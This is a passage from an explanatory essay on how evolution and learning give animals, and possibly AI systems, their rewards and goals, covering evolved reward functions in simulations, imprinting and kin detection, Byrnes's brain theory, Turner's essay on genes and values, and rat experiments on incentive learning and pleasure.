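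0.147 × (1 if fed, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second part rewards novelty. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing from it, while repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9 × 0.989, or about 0.89.

Over 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate 409 worms on average. Agents rewarded only for eating ate about one, because they got stuck where the model wrongly predicted food. Agents that moved completely at random ate 61. The reward for novelty kept the agent moving through the corridors without correcting the model.

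Engineers sometimes add "shaping rewards", which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. These rewards are equivalent to giving the learner better initial estimates of value, and their influence disappears as it learns. Such a temporary hint would not have helped the worm-eater, because its mistake was permanent. It needed a lasting reason to explore, even after it had found its first meal.

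### Letting births and deaths choose

In these experiments, Singh and colleagues searched through a list of reward functions for the best one, and no agent reproduced. The search shows which reward function selection would favour if it could find it. Other researchers have let reward functions evolve.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes early work from 1991 in which David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated agents that each inherited two neural networks. One network chose the agent's actions and changed with learning. The other evaluated the agent's situation, stayed fixed for life, and guided the changes in the first. Singh and colleagues classify these inherited evaluations as secondary rewards. A comparable case would be a thirsty animal born already valuing the reeds on the way to the pool.

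*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming, an evolutionary search over computer programs, to find reward functions for the hungry-thirsty world. The search, which was not limited to a fixed list of numbers, found a function slightly better than the best of the 3,240. Adding as many as four irrelevant variables with random values slowed the search relatively little. This suggests that evolution can select what matters from a larger set of things to reward, though the world was still very simple.

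Niekum still judged each reward function by a fitness score set in advance. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth*, removed the score and let agents live, reproduce and die in a shared world. Agents gained energy by eating and lost it by moving and simply staying alive. Those with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, while old age made death more likely. A child had to learn how to behave from scratch, but it inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes:

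reward = w(food) × food eaten + 0.01 × w(movement) × force of movement

Both weights started near zero. After about ten million time steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was positive in almost all of the last agents in each of five runs, and usually above 4. Kanagawa and Doya expected the weight for movement to be negative, like fatigue, because movement uses energy, but it was slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in two. They suggest that a reward for moving helps newborns that have not yet found food, though it makes experienced foragers waste energy.

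Scarcity also affected which reward functions evolved. In a smaller world with the same supply of food, agents ate more than four times as much per step, and the weight for food stayed small, presumably because agents with poor reward functions could survive there too. When the food supply moved periodically from one corner to another, the weight for movement was mostly negative in all five runs.

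When the simulation included poisonous food, which cost agents energy and which they could tell from normal food, agents in most runs still evolved a positive reward for eating it. Kanagawa and Doya note that the reward for normal food was larger, and they compare the less important rewards to personal preferences, which can vary widely. Each child also inherited all its weights from a single parent, so a harmful weight for poison may have spread along with a useful weight for food. With so few runs, it is hard to tell how much was due to selection and how much to chance. Either way, the result is a good reason not to assume that everything an animal finds rewarding helped its ancestors.

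### Making fitness itself the reward

One alternative to a proxy that can reward poison is to reward fitness directly, as Abrantes and colleagues did in a simulated world where agents could gather food, fight and reproduce. At each time step, an agent was rewarded for every living agent, itself included, in proportion to the share of genes they had in common. When it died, it received a final reward for the copies of its genes that would exist afterwards, with later copies counting for less.

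The agents learned to survive, then to reproduce, and later to stop attacking their relatives. Eventually, old agents that could no longer breed let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. Abrantes and colleagues also trained other agents with an evolutionary algorithm that didn't use step-by-step rewards. When they put the best families from each method in the same world, the families that learned from the fitness reward consistently drove the others to extinction.

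This is consistent with the argument that animals need intermediate rewards. The agents received information that no animal has. The program counted the copies of their genes and gave them their relatedness to their neighbours, the size of their family and the size of the whole population. Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward is possible only in a simulation. The agents also didn't have to learn everything in a single life, because the same policy, or way of choosing actions, continued to improve over many simulated lives. Because the comparison was with a different training method, it does not show whether rewards for food or safety would have worked better.

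Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, propose a similar reward, which adds other agents' payoffs to an agent's own in proportion to their genetic similarity. They tested it in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Selfish players do best by refusing, whatever the other does. With the new reward, cooperation pays when

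h × b > c

where h is the share of genes the players have in common. This matches Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton proposed to explain when natural selection favours helping relatives. If c is 1 and b is 2, for example, players should cooperate when they share more than half their genes.

In the first experiment, 64 agents played against one another and could learn a separate response to each opponent. They learned to cooperate roughly when the rule predicts. In the second, agents had to treat all opponents alike, but lived in communities of genetically identical neighbours. They cooperated more when they had fewer connections to other communities. Rosseau and colleagues ran only these two experiments. For future work, they describe a larger world with births, deaths, mutations and scarce food, and three ways to reward the survival or spread of genes in it.

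The first result is unsurprising because the rule follows directly from the reward. The agents only had to learn which of two actions gave more reward, and they received that reward immediately. A reward for fitness would be much harder for an animal to use, because the animal would have to work out how its behaviour would affect its relatives' survival years later.

### Why good fortune stops feeling good

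So far, each reward function has assigned fixed amounts to events, except for the novelty reward, which fell when an agent repeated itself. People's pleasures also seem to fade with repetition. Economists have argued that this fading could be a useful design feature because it lets a limited signal make finer distinctions.

As an invented example, suppose a reward signal can only vary between 0 and 1, and an animal cannot detect differences smaller than 0.05. If the scale has to cover every meal from 0 to 1,000 calories, the animal can only distinguish meals that differ by at least 50 calories. In a lean season, the available meals might all have between 100 and 200 calories. If the scale adjusts to that range, the animal can detect a difference of 5 calories. But the reward then no longer measures how good a meal is in absolute terms. A 200-calorie meal gets a reward of 1 in the lean season,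 but would get 0 in a rich season when every alternative was better.

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, credit Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2007) with developing this idea in a formal model, where reward is limited in size and small differences are hard to detect. Robson and Samuelson cite some physical evidence for the limit on size. Electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres made neurons fire faster up to a point, after which stronger stimulation had no further effect.

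Rayo and Becker's model has no links between one period and the next. Robson and Samuelson add a second period, in which an agent makes another choice after learning how the first one turned out. They prove that, if the agent can detect very small differences, the best reward for the second choice is close to all or nothing. It is 1 if the agent's total fitness is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. In the simplest version, the threshold is

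(1 + k)z + f

where z is the fitness gained in the first period, k is the extra fitness that each unit of z brings in the second, and f is what the best second choice adds on average. Good fortune in the first period therefore raises the standard for the second. An agent that makes the best choice gets the reward only if its luck in the second period is better than average, which happens half the time. An agent with an excellent start is no more likely to get it than one with a terrible start.

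An all-or-nothing reward can guide a choice because luck also affects the outcome, so a slightly worse choice slightly lowers the chance of reaching the threshold. Giving the lowest possible reward below the threshold and the highest above it makes the expected reward fall as steeply as possible when the agent chooses badly.

If an agent knew that success would raise its standards, it would have less reason to pursue success. In the model, the agent therefore has to make its first choice without anticipating this adjustment, and it overestimates how much the outcome will affect how it feels. Robson and Samuelson connect this with a finding by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman (1998) that people expect to be happier in California, mainly because of the weather, though people who live there are no happier than anyone else. This fits the theory, but people could make the same mistake just because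 being asked about California makes them think too much about sunshine.

Habituation can also occur without a change in the reward function. In the learning rule for the thirsty animal, a drink is always worth 1, but the error (the difference between what the animal gets and what it expected) falls to zero as it learns to expect the drink. If felt pleasure corresponds to that error, it will fade even though the reward stays the same. If it corresponds to the reward, fading pleasure suggests that the reward has adjusted, as in Robson and Samuelson's model.

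Robson and Samuelson assume that their agents respond to anticipated feelings, but the argument would also work for a signal that nobody feels. A camera in a dark room, for example, adjusts its exposure without feeling anything, and it also uses a limited range to show small differences.

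## How genes can fix a goal before any learning

Unlike real animals, the simulated agents in the last section had a world already labelled by their programmers, so a reward function could refer to "hungry" or "half-open box" before the agent had learned anything. Genes build a brain before it has formed any concepts. Its later concepts will consist of connections among neurons, and the individual's experience partly determines which neurons. So genes cannot simply make an animal value "my child" or "high status", because nothing in the brain corresponds to either phrase yet.

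In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, called it mysterious how genes make people care about how others regard them. He could see how genes produce a desire for food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical and genes can connect the neurons that detect it to the neurons that release dopamine. But no sense organ detects how others regard us, so the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. Sutskever thinks such social desires evolved fairly recently and are very reliable, even in people with serious mental disorders, but he knew of no good hypothesis about how genes produce them.

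Sutskever considered but rejected the idea that genes might make people value whatever activates the neurons at a certain location in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The idea relies on the regions of the cortex being in roughly the same places in most people. He rejected it because surgeons sometimes remove half of a child's brain, and the usual regions then develop in the remaining half. Blindness from birth also changes what large areas of the cortex do, yet blind people still care about others.

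### Wiring a cue to a response

Genes can avoid the problem by connecting parts whose positions they control. A dark shape that grows quickly in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird diving at the mouse. Signals from the mouse's eyes reach the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain whose circuits are mostly innate. Genes can build a detector for growing dark shapes there and connect it to circuits for running away. The mouse can then flee without a concept of a hawk or experience of an earlier attack.

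This is a fixed response, but a similar detector could trigger a reward signal. Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, is sceptical about how much genes can specify but accepts that they could wire a detector for cute faces to the release of reward.

A cue can also work just by directing attention. According to a commenter on Turner's essay, researchers used to think that the fear of snakes and spiders was itself innate, but more recent work suggests that the visual system gives extra attention to such shapes, so people have more chances to become afraid of them. Either mechanism fits Samuelson and Swinkels' argument that selection should favour a stubborn fear of snakes, though a bias in attention would also need something to keep the fear from fading.

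### Letting a cue choose what to learn

In a process called filial imprinting, chicks and goslings readily learn what to follow during a short sensitive period after hatching. An innate detector responds to something like a large moving object that stays nearby. The young bird approaches the object, learns what it looks like, and then follows it in preference to others. In nature the object is almost always its mother, so the bird learns to recognise a particular individual whose appearance its genes could not have specified.

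Goslings imprinted on the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz and followed him, and birds can even imprint on a glider. The starting cue includes shape as well as movement. In the 1980s, Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that chicks reared in the dark came to prefer a stuffed hen to a box, and that the head and neck mattered most. This rough preference is enough to direct a chick to its mother when the alternatives are mostly grass and stones.

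Imprinting is more precise than a fixed detector, but it depends heavily on what happens to be around early in life. A mistake made in the sensitive period can last long after the bird has seen many real hens.

### Recognising a sibling

Siblings are harder to identify than mothers because no single look or smell marks them out. Genes could instead rely on a cue that usually went with kinship in our evolutionary past. In the nineteenth century, the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together as small children develop a sexual aversion to each other. Among our ancestors, most of those people would have been siblings.

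Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2007), in *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection*, tested this idea along with a second cue. A child who sees its mother caring for a newborn has excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling. Only older siblings can have seen this, so younger siblings would have to rely on the number of years they had lived with the other child.

The researchers questioned about 600 people about their families. To measure altruism, they asked what favours participants had done for a sibling and whether they would donate a kidney to that sibling. They also asked how disgusting participants found the idea of sex with the sibling, and how wrong they considered sibling incest among other people.

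Among people who had not seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, those who had lived with the sibling longer tended to show more altruism and more sexual aversion toward them. Among older siblings who had seen it, the number of years made little difference. This is quite strong evidence against the explanation that people grow fonder of anyone they live with, which would predict an effect of years in both groups. The cues also predicted both altruism and aversion, as expected if the brain makes one estimate of kinship and uses it for both. Still, this was a survey, and families whose children grow up apart may differ in other ways.

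In an earlier study (2003), the same researchers found that the number of years people had lived with other children while growing up predicted how strongly they condemned sibling incest, even when those children were not genetic relatives. Once the researchers accounted for those years, people's beliefs about whether they were related had no further effect.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

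Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a theory of the brain in which innate cues guide learning. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which "learns from scratch", and a steering subsystem, which does not. Learning from scratch means that a part's output is useless at first and becomes useful only through experience. He says the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits produce innate reactions and send reward and other training signals to the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel and a human have similar learning machinery, but the squirrel gets a reward for burying nuts and the human gets one for social status.

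The theory would explain why mammals process vision in two places. The visual cortex learns to recognise patterns, but genes cannot connect one of those patterns to an escape circuit, because they cannot determine in advance which neurons will represent it. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own, cruder visual system, the superior colliculus.

Many researchers reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, lists most evolutionary psychologists among his opponents, including Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker. They think evolution has built specialised modules into the cortex. If they are right, genes may be able to connect a goal to more parts of the brain than Byrnes allows. The sibling study fits either view because it identifies the cues people use but not the circuits that process them.

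Byrnes also argues that all motivation, including the desire for justice, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. He points out that MuZero, a program that learns games through planning and reward, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. His opponents could reply that the cortex is not that sort of program. His better evidence is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability.

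Counts of cell types also give the theory some support. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases that classify mouse brain neurons by the genes they use. Most neurons are in regions such as the cortex and cerebellum, but those regions repeat largely the same types. The greatest variety is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes's division would predict this, because a circuit that learns can consist of many copies of a few types, whereas genes need distinct types to connect particular neurons without any learning.

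Chen and Macosko's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it is not independent support, since they thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea and helping during the writing. Cell variety also has uses unrelated to goals. One of their examples is swallowing, which requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. The atlases are good evidence that genes specify the deep regions in more detail, but they do not show how much of that detail concerns what the animal wants.

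### Training a predictor of innate reactions

Byrnes answers Sutskever's puzzle by proposing that the learning subsystem learns to predict the steering subsystem's innate reactions. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, explained this idea to Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025).

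Byrnes's main example is a spider. A small, dark thing skittering toward the body triggers an innate flinch. Elsewhere in the brain, a group of neurons receives signals from many learned concepts and learns to predict the flinch shortly before it happens. Connections from concepts that help predict it get stronger, and the rest weaken. Byrnes calls such a predictor a Thought Assessor.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could pick out the right concept. Suppose the predictor adds up the weights of all active concepts to get its prediction. Each of those weights then changes by half the error, which is the actual flinch (1 or 0) minus the prediction. Both weights start at 0.

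| Event | Prediction | Flinch | Weight of "spider" afterwards | Weight of "garden" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider runs over a hand in the garden | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The garden, with no spider | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Another spider in the garden | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| The garden, with no spider | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.19 |

With more such events, the weight of "spider" approaches 1 and that of "garden" approaches 0. If someone then says, "There's a spider on your back", the words activate the concept and the predictor responds, even though nothing has triggered the innate detector. The steering subsystem can react to this prediction, for instance with a shudder or a negative reward. The genes only had to specify the flinch, its crude trigger and the rule for changing the weights, not where the concept would form. The theory is therefore compatible with cases of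 people who were born blind or lost half their brain.

The rule looks much like the one for learned value, but it predicts a particular reaction instead of total future reward. Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for reactions such as crying, getting goosebumps or tasting salt. A separate prediction of saltiness might help explain why rats deprived of salt for the first time seek out a source of salt they used to dislike.

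One learned concept can also help to train the next. Marblestone, in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, describes a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that starts with an innate detector for events in which one object moves another. The mover is often a hand, so the model uses these events to learn what hands look like. It then uses an innate face detector and the assumption that people tend to look at their hands to learn to judge where a person is looking. In infants, following someone's gaze could help with imitation and understanding other minds.

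Marblestone's best biological evidence that a reward signal can depend on something learned comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. No gene could contain the older bird's song, but the young bird's reward signal depends on it. This shows that genes can set up a reward for matching a learned standard, but not that the brain uses Thought Assessors to do it.

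Marblestone applies the theory to a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. The steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague, but a predictor trained on innate shame reactions might respond to the thought of one. The theory still has to explain what triggers shame before any predictor exists. The innate cue is clear enough for the spider, but for status Marblestone mentions only "innate heuristics", and he acknowledges that much of the theory still needs working out. Byrnes's proposal explains well how a desire could spread from a crude cue to an abstract concept, but it doesn't yet identify the crude cues for being well regarded, so Sutskever's puzzle is only partly solved.

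### Whether human values are out of the genes' reach

Turner draws a more sweeping conclusion from the problem. Suppose engineers want to build an AI that values trees. Before training it, they cannot write a program that will find its concept of a tree, because they do not know where or how the concept will form. (This may be easier if the AI already has human concepts before they try to give it goals.) Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle with the human concept of death, so they cannot directly make people afraid when they think about dying. He argues that they also could not build a circuit that detects thoughts about cheating on a partner or about someone else's higher status. He infers that human values mostly come from fairly simple innate machinery combined with learning.

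He argues that at least one of three possibilities must be true: the problem is solvable and evolution solved it, evolution solved it in a way that AI engineers cannot copy, or genes cannot directly access most of the interesting things people think about. He favours the third. He first gave a less than 4% chance that genes had produced a circuit that checks whether someone is thinking about other people. He later put the chance that genes access several interesting mental events at about 8%, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of arguments from the 1950s that calling a behaviour innate does not explain how it develops.

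One reply is that genes could pick out a concept by examples instead of by its location in the brain. They might, for instance, build a crude innate detector that fires when a tree is in view. The neurons that respond most strongly at those moments would then be treated as the concept of a tree. The spider example in Byrnes's theory works roughly this way.

Another commenter argues that Turner neglects the body. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits that tracked hunger, danger and readiness to mate. Newer parts of the brain learned to predict those bodily states, so the sight or thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates the old fear circuits. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these older circuits, but he wanted evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts. The example of the armed person makes such access fairly plausible for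 danger, but less so for being cheated or holding a low rank, which have no obvious bodily state of their own.

A third commenter proposes that a crude cue can identify the right learned circuit during a critical period, as in imprinting, after which the learned circuit takes over. For jealousy, attraction might first direct attention to a particular person, and then smiles, eye contact and laughter might help the brain learn to recognise that this person is attracted to someone else. Turner replies that imprinting relies on things an animal can sense directly, which he never claimed were inaccessible. He gets stuck when he tries to think of a cue that would reliably identify "someone is cheating me".

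*The heritability of human values* raises a different objection to this line of argument, drawn from behaviour genetics, which is that people's values vary partly because of their genes. But genes can influence a trait without specifying it. Mathematical ability is heritable, although our ancestors faced no selection for algebra, and genes might affect it by changing how well certain brain regions learn. Genes could likewise affect values by changing the strength of a simple drive. By one estimate, in a comment on the same critique, innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

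Turner's argument is convincing against the idea that genes build a circuit that looks for a learned concept at a fixed address. It is much weaker against the claim that genes can reliably attach a desire to a concept by training something to find it. He doesn't really deny this claim, since he expects genes to have indirect ways of guiding people toward values that helped their ancestors. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how reliable such guidance can be for concepts far removed from the senses.

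### Beetles that court beer bottles

An animal whose goal depends on a cue can pursue the wrong object when something else matches the cue. In Western Australia, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which they described in *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983). The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as the females' pitted wing cases do. When the researchers put four bottles on the ground, two attracted males within half an hour, and they saw six males mount bottles in all. The beetles stayed until someone removed them, and one kept trying to mate while ants bit his genitals. A wine bottle of a different shade of brown attracted none.

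A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated cue that works better than the natural one. Niko Tinbergen found an example in herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

Such responses make sense if the detector evolved only in response to things that ancestors met. A male beetle had to distinguish females from twigs, stones and other insects. Always preferring the bigger, browner and shinier object would do this about as well as an accurate description of a female, and might even lead him to larger females that laid more eggs. Before people left bottles in the bush, the lack of an upper limit on size did no harm to males with this preference.

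Learning changes which mistakes an animal makes. A gosling that has imprinted on its mother is no longer easy to fool with a large moving object, but one that imprinted on a person may stay attached to people. The kinship cue can create an aversion between unrelated children who grow up together, and siblings raised apart may not develop one.

### Whether a learned object can belong to a hard-wired goal

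The gosling's attachment is hard to classify as either a hard-wired goal or a learned one. Its genes specify how it will settle on a goose, but not which goose. The gosling also seems to want to be near her for her own sake, unlike the thirsty animal that learns to visit a pool because it needs water.

Two processes could produce this attachment. The cue might mark the goose as the thing to stay close to, giving the gosling a goal it did not acquire through reward. It seems reasonable to call this goal hard-wired in a broad sense, because the genes create the role and the gosling learns only which individual fills it. Alternatively, the cue might trigger a reward signal whenever the goose is near, and the gosling would come to want her because of that reward. The goal would then be learned, although the genes would still make it very likely. A commenter on Turner's essay raises both possibilities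 for imprinting and suspects that both occur.

An experiment could in principle distinguish the two processes. If researchers blocked the reward signal during the sensitive period without otherwise impairing the gosling's ability to learn, and the gosling still formed an attachment, that attachment could not have come from reward. Watching a normal gosling follow its mother cannot show which process is responsible, because either would produce the same behavior.

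Byrnes's predictors combine the two processes. A predictor learns which concepts go with a flinch by comparing its predictions with actual flinches, without needing reward. Its output can then trigger a reward signal, which trains further desires and aversions. A person's fear of spiders could begin with a hard-wired reaction, and she could then learn to prefer a flat on the fifth floor, where she expects fewer spiders.

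It is also unclear what a cue-based goal is aimed at. One could describe the male beetle as wanting a female and mistaking the bottle for one, or as wanting something big, brown and shiny. The second description seems better, because nothing the beetle discovers on the bottle makes him give up. His behaviour may even be a fixed response with no goal behind it. People's aversion to incest seems partly similar, since in the 2003 study it varied with years of living together and not with beliefs about kinship. But people can also look for a sibling they have never met, because they have learned what a sibling is. The same person may have an aversion directed at "someone I grew up with" and a desire directed at "my brother". If a DNA test showed that he was not her brother, only the desire would change.

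## How pleasure turns a bodily need into a goal

To drink at the right time, an animal has to combine two kinds of information. Receptors in its body detect that it is short of water, but it has to rely on memory to find its way to a pool.

Dickinson and Balleine (2010) argue in *Hedonics*, a chapter of *Pleasures of the Brain*, that felt pleasure and displeasure connect bodily needs to goals. They divide an animal's psychology into two systems. The first consists of reflexes and habits, which bodily states such as thirst and nausea affect directly. The second plans by combining beliefs about what an action leads to with a value for that outcome, but it has no direct access to the body's needs. When the animal tastes something, the reflex system reacts, and the animal feels this reaction as delight or disgust. The planning system then gives the food a matching value, which it can use in later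 plans.

### A watermelon in Palermo

The idea came from Anthony Dickinson's holiday in Sicily. One hot afternoon he ate his first watermelon, in a market square in Palermo, and found it delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was sick. A couple of days later he was thirsty again and walked back to the square for more watermelon. The sight of it made him briefly nauseous, and it tasted disgusting. He has avoided watermelon ever since.

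A new flavour followed by illness can produce a strong aversion, even if the illness comes more than an hour later. Dickinson's body had apparently acquired the aversion on the first night, but he went on wanting watermelon until he tried it again.

Dickinson and Balleine repeated this sequence with thirsty rats. The rats learned in one session to press a lever for a sugar solution they had never tasted before, and then received an injection that made them mildly ill. In a later test, they pressed the lever as readily as if they had never been ill. The lever no longer produced any solution, so they could not discover that the solution now tasted bad. A second group tasted the solution in another cage between the illness and the test, and was very reluctant to press.

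The researchers then used drugs to change how the rats reacted to the taste. Rats that took ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, before tasting the solution again later pressed the lever for it more. Taking the drug during the lever test made no difference. In another experiment, rats that ate a food while on midazolam, a sedative that also strengthens rats' positive reactions to tastes, later pressed more for that food.

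If the rats had avoided the lever because the thought of the solution made them feel sick, the anti-nausea drug ondansetron should have made them press more during the lever test, but it didn't. It seems that the reaction to a taste sets the value of a goal, and that the animal can then act on that value without feeling anything. On this account, pleasure can train the rat to want something even if the rat doesn't want the pleasure itself.

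These experiments do not show that the reaction has to be conscious, because ondansetron would have the same effect if it blocked an unfelt signal. Dickinson and Balleine claim that evolution used feeling here, but they acknowledge that an unfelt signal could in principle have served the same function.

### Pressing for unneeded food

Hunger and thirst also seem to affect planning through what Dickinson and Balleine call incentive learning, in which an animal learns how good something is in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state.

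*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes an experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Before the training, half of the rats had eaten the pellets on days when they were not hungry. After the training, he let half of each group eat as much as they liked and kept the others hungry. He then gave all the rats the lever, which no longer produced pellets.

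Sated rats pressed the lever less than hungry rats only if they had previously eaten the pellets while sated. Sated rats without that experience pressed as much as hungry rats, although they had no need for food. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports the same pattern when rats ate the pellets while sated after training rather than before it. Rigoli (2025) notes in *On the origin of the reward function* that when the lever did deliver food, sated rats stopped pressing after a few trials.

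Lopez and colleagues tested whether thirst works the same way. Their 32 rats were all thirsty when they learned to press for a flavoured drink. The groups differed in whether they had been thirsty when they first tried the drink and whether they were thirsty at the test.

| State when the rats first tried the drink | State at the test | Presses at the test, as a percentage of the last training session |
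|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The rats in the bottom row pressed reliably less than the others. The 107% looks odd, but it did not differ significantly from the thirsty groups' results, and each group had only eight rats.

In a second experiment, 36 rats could press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Each rat had first tried one of the drinks while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had first tried while not thirsty. This suggests that they valued each drink separately and knew which action produced it. A general loss of interest in the test chamber is therefore an unlikely explanation for the first result.

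These results are good evidence against a simple hard-wired goal of being fed or hydrated, at least for actions such as pressing a lever. A rat with that goal should have stopped working once it had what it needed. Habit does not explain the results well either, because although long training can make rats press automatically, the rats that adjusted in these experiments had the same training as those that did not.

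One detail of Balleine's experiment complicates this conclusion. In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Steven Byrnes points out that the sated rats that kept pressing the lever rarely opened the flap to the food tray. Other rats that had learned to press when they weren't hungry pressed slowly when they were hungry for the first time, but often opened the flap. A change in hunger therefore immediately affected how often the rats opened the flap, the last step toward food, when it had not yet affected how much they pressed the lever. The smell of food near the flap might explain this, but a later experiment also found that incentive learning mattered more for distant consequences than for nearly immediate ones.

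### A common currency for competing needs

The French physiologist Michel Cabanac found that people enjoyed a sweet taste when they needed sugar but disliked it once their bodies had enough. He called such changes alliesthesia. Similarly, a cool breeze feels pleasant to someone who is too hot and unpleasant to someone who is already cold.

These changes make pleasure useful for choosing between needs. An animal that is both hungry and cold may have to decide whether to look for food or stay in its nest. Calories and degrees have no common unit, but the animal could compare how pleasant eating and staying warm would be. Cabanac proposed that pleasure is a common currency for all such choices. He supported this with experiments in which people rated the pleasantness of each option separately, and their ratings predicted what they chose.

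Dickinson and Balleine accept that pleasure lets an animal value very different things, but they think the animal chooses between them using stored values that involve no feeling. Cabanac's experiments do not settle this, because stored values that came from past pleasures would also match people's ratings. The drug experiments support the stored-value account, at least in rats. Choices based on stored values can also reflect considerations other than pleasure, such as a person's reasons for taking a medicine that tastes awful.

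### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argue that enjoying a reward and pursuing it can occur separately. An animal may still enjoy food but not try to get it, which wouldn't happen if animals pursued things simply because they expected pleasure from them. Berridge and Robinson distinguish "liking", the pleasure reaction to a reward, from "wanting", the pull that a reward or a cue for it has on the animal. They use quotation marks because an animal can have either reaction without being conscious of it.

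Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces and mouths. When sugar solution touches a rat's tongue, the rat makes movements that help it swallow. When the solution is bitter, the rat gapes and tries to get rid of it. The reaction to sugar seems related to pleasure. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) cites evidence that blocking the brain's natural opioids with drugs weakens this reaction in rats and makes people rate tasty food as less pleasant.

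Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, studied rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical that many scientists had thought produced pleasure. Such rats stop feeding themselves, but they still showed normal liking when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for wanting rewards, but not for liking them or learning about them.

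Experiments with drugs support part of this conclusion. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) found in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* that a dopamine-blocking drug stopped a cue for reward from making rats work harder. Dickinson and Balleine cite evidence that another dopamine blocker leaves facial reactions to tastes intact. According to the Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting*, liking comes from small "hotspots" in the brain, and several other brain systems once thought to produce pleasure do not.

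The rats without dopamine are strong evidence that pleasure is not enough to make an animal pursue something. They are weaker evidence about what the animal values, because dopamine is also important for starting movements. A rat might still value sugar but be unable to pursue it.

Dickinson and Balleine think that wanting mainly drives habits and responses to cues, while liking gives goals their value. They object that Berridge and Robinson's theory does not explain why animals like anything at all, if wanting is what moves them. Dickinson and Balleine's own theory gives liking a purpose, but it must also assume that liking is conscious.

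### Reward as a return to balance

In the 1940s and 1950s, many psychologists accepted Clark Hull's theory that something is rewarding because it reduces a bodily need, or "drive". The theory had trouble explaining experiments in which food reached the stomach without being tasted. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes rats that could press a bar to send food directly into their stomachs. In some studies they did not learn to press it, and in others they took in only about 30% of their normal calories. Hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk, but walked slowly to one where they expected to get it through a stomach tube.

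Keramati and Gutkin combined Hull's idea with reinforcement learning. Their formula is

reward = D(state before) − D(state after)

D measures how far the body is from its set points, which are its ideal levels of water, glucose, temperature and so on. To calculate D, they take the gap between each level and its set point, raise it to the power n, add the results, and take the m-th root:

D = (|gap 1|ⁿ + |gap 2|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

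n must be greater than m, and m must be greater than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, D for a single need is the square of the gap. Suppose an animal is 10 units short of water and each drink supplies 4 units.

| Drink | Water level before | Water level after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 short | 6 short | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| Second | 6 short | 2 short | 36 | 4 | 32 |
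| Third | 2 short | 2 over | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 over | 6 over | 4 | 36 | −32 |

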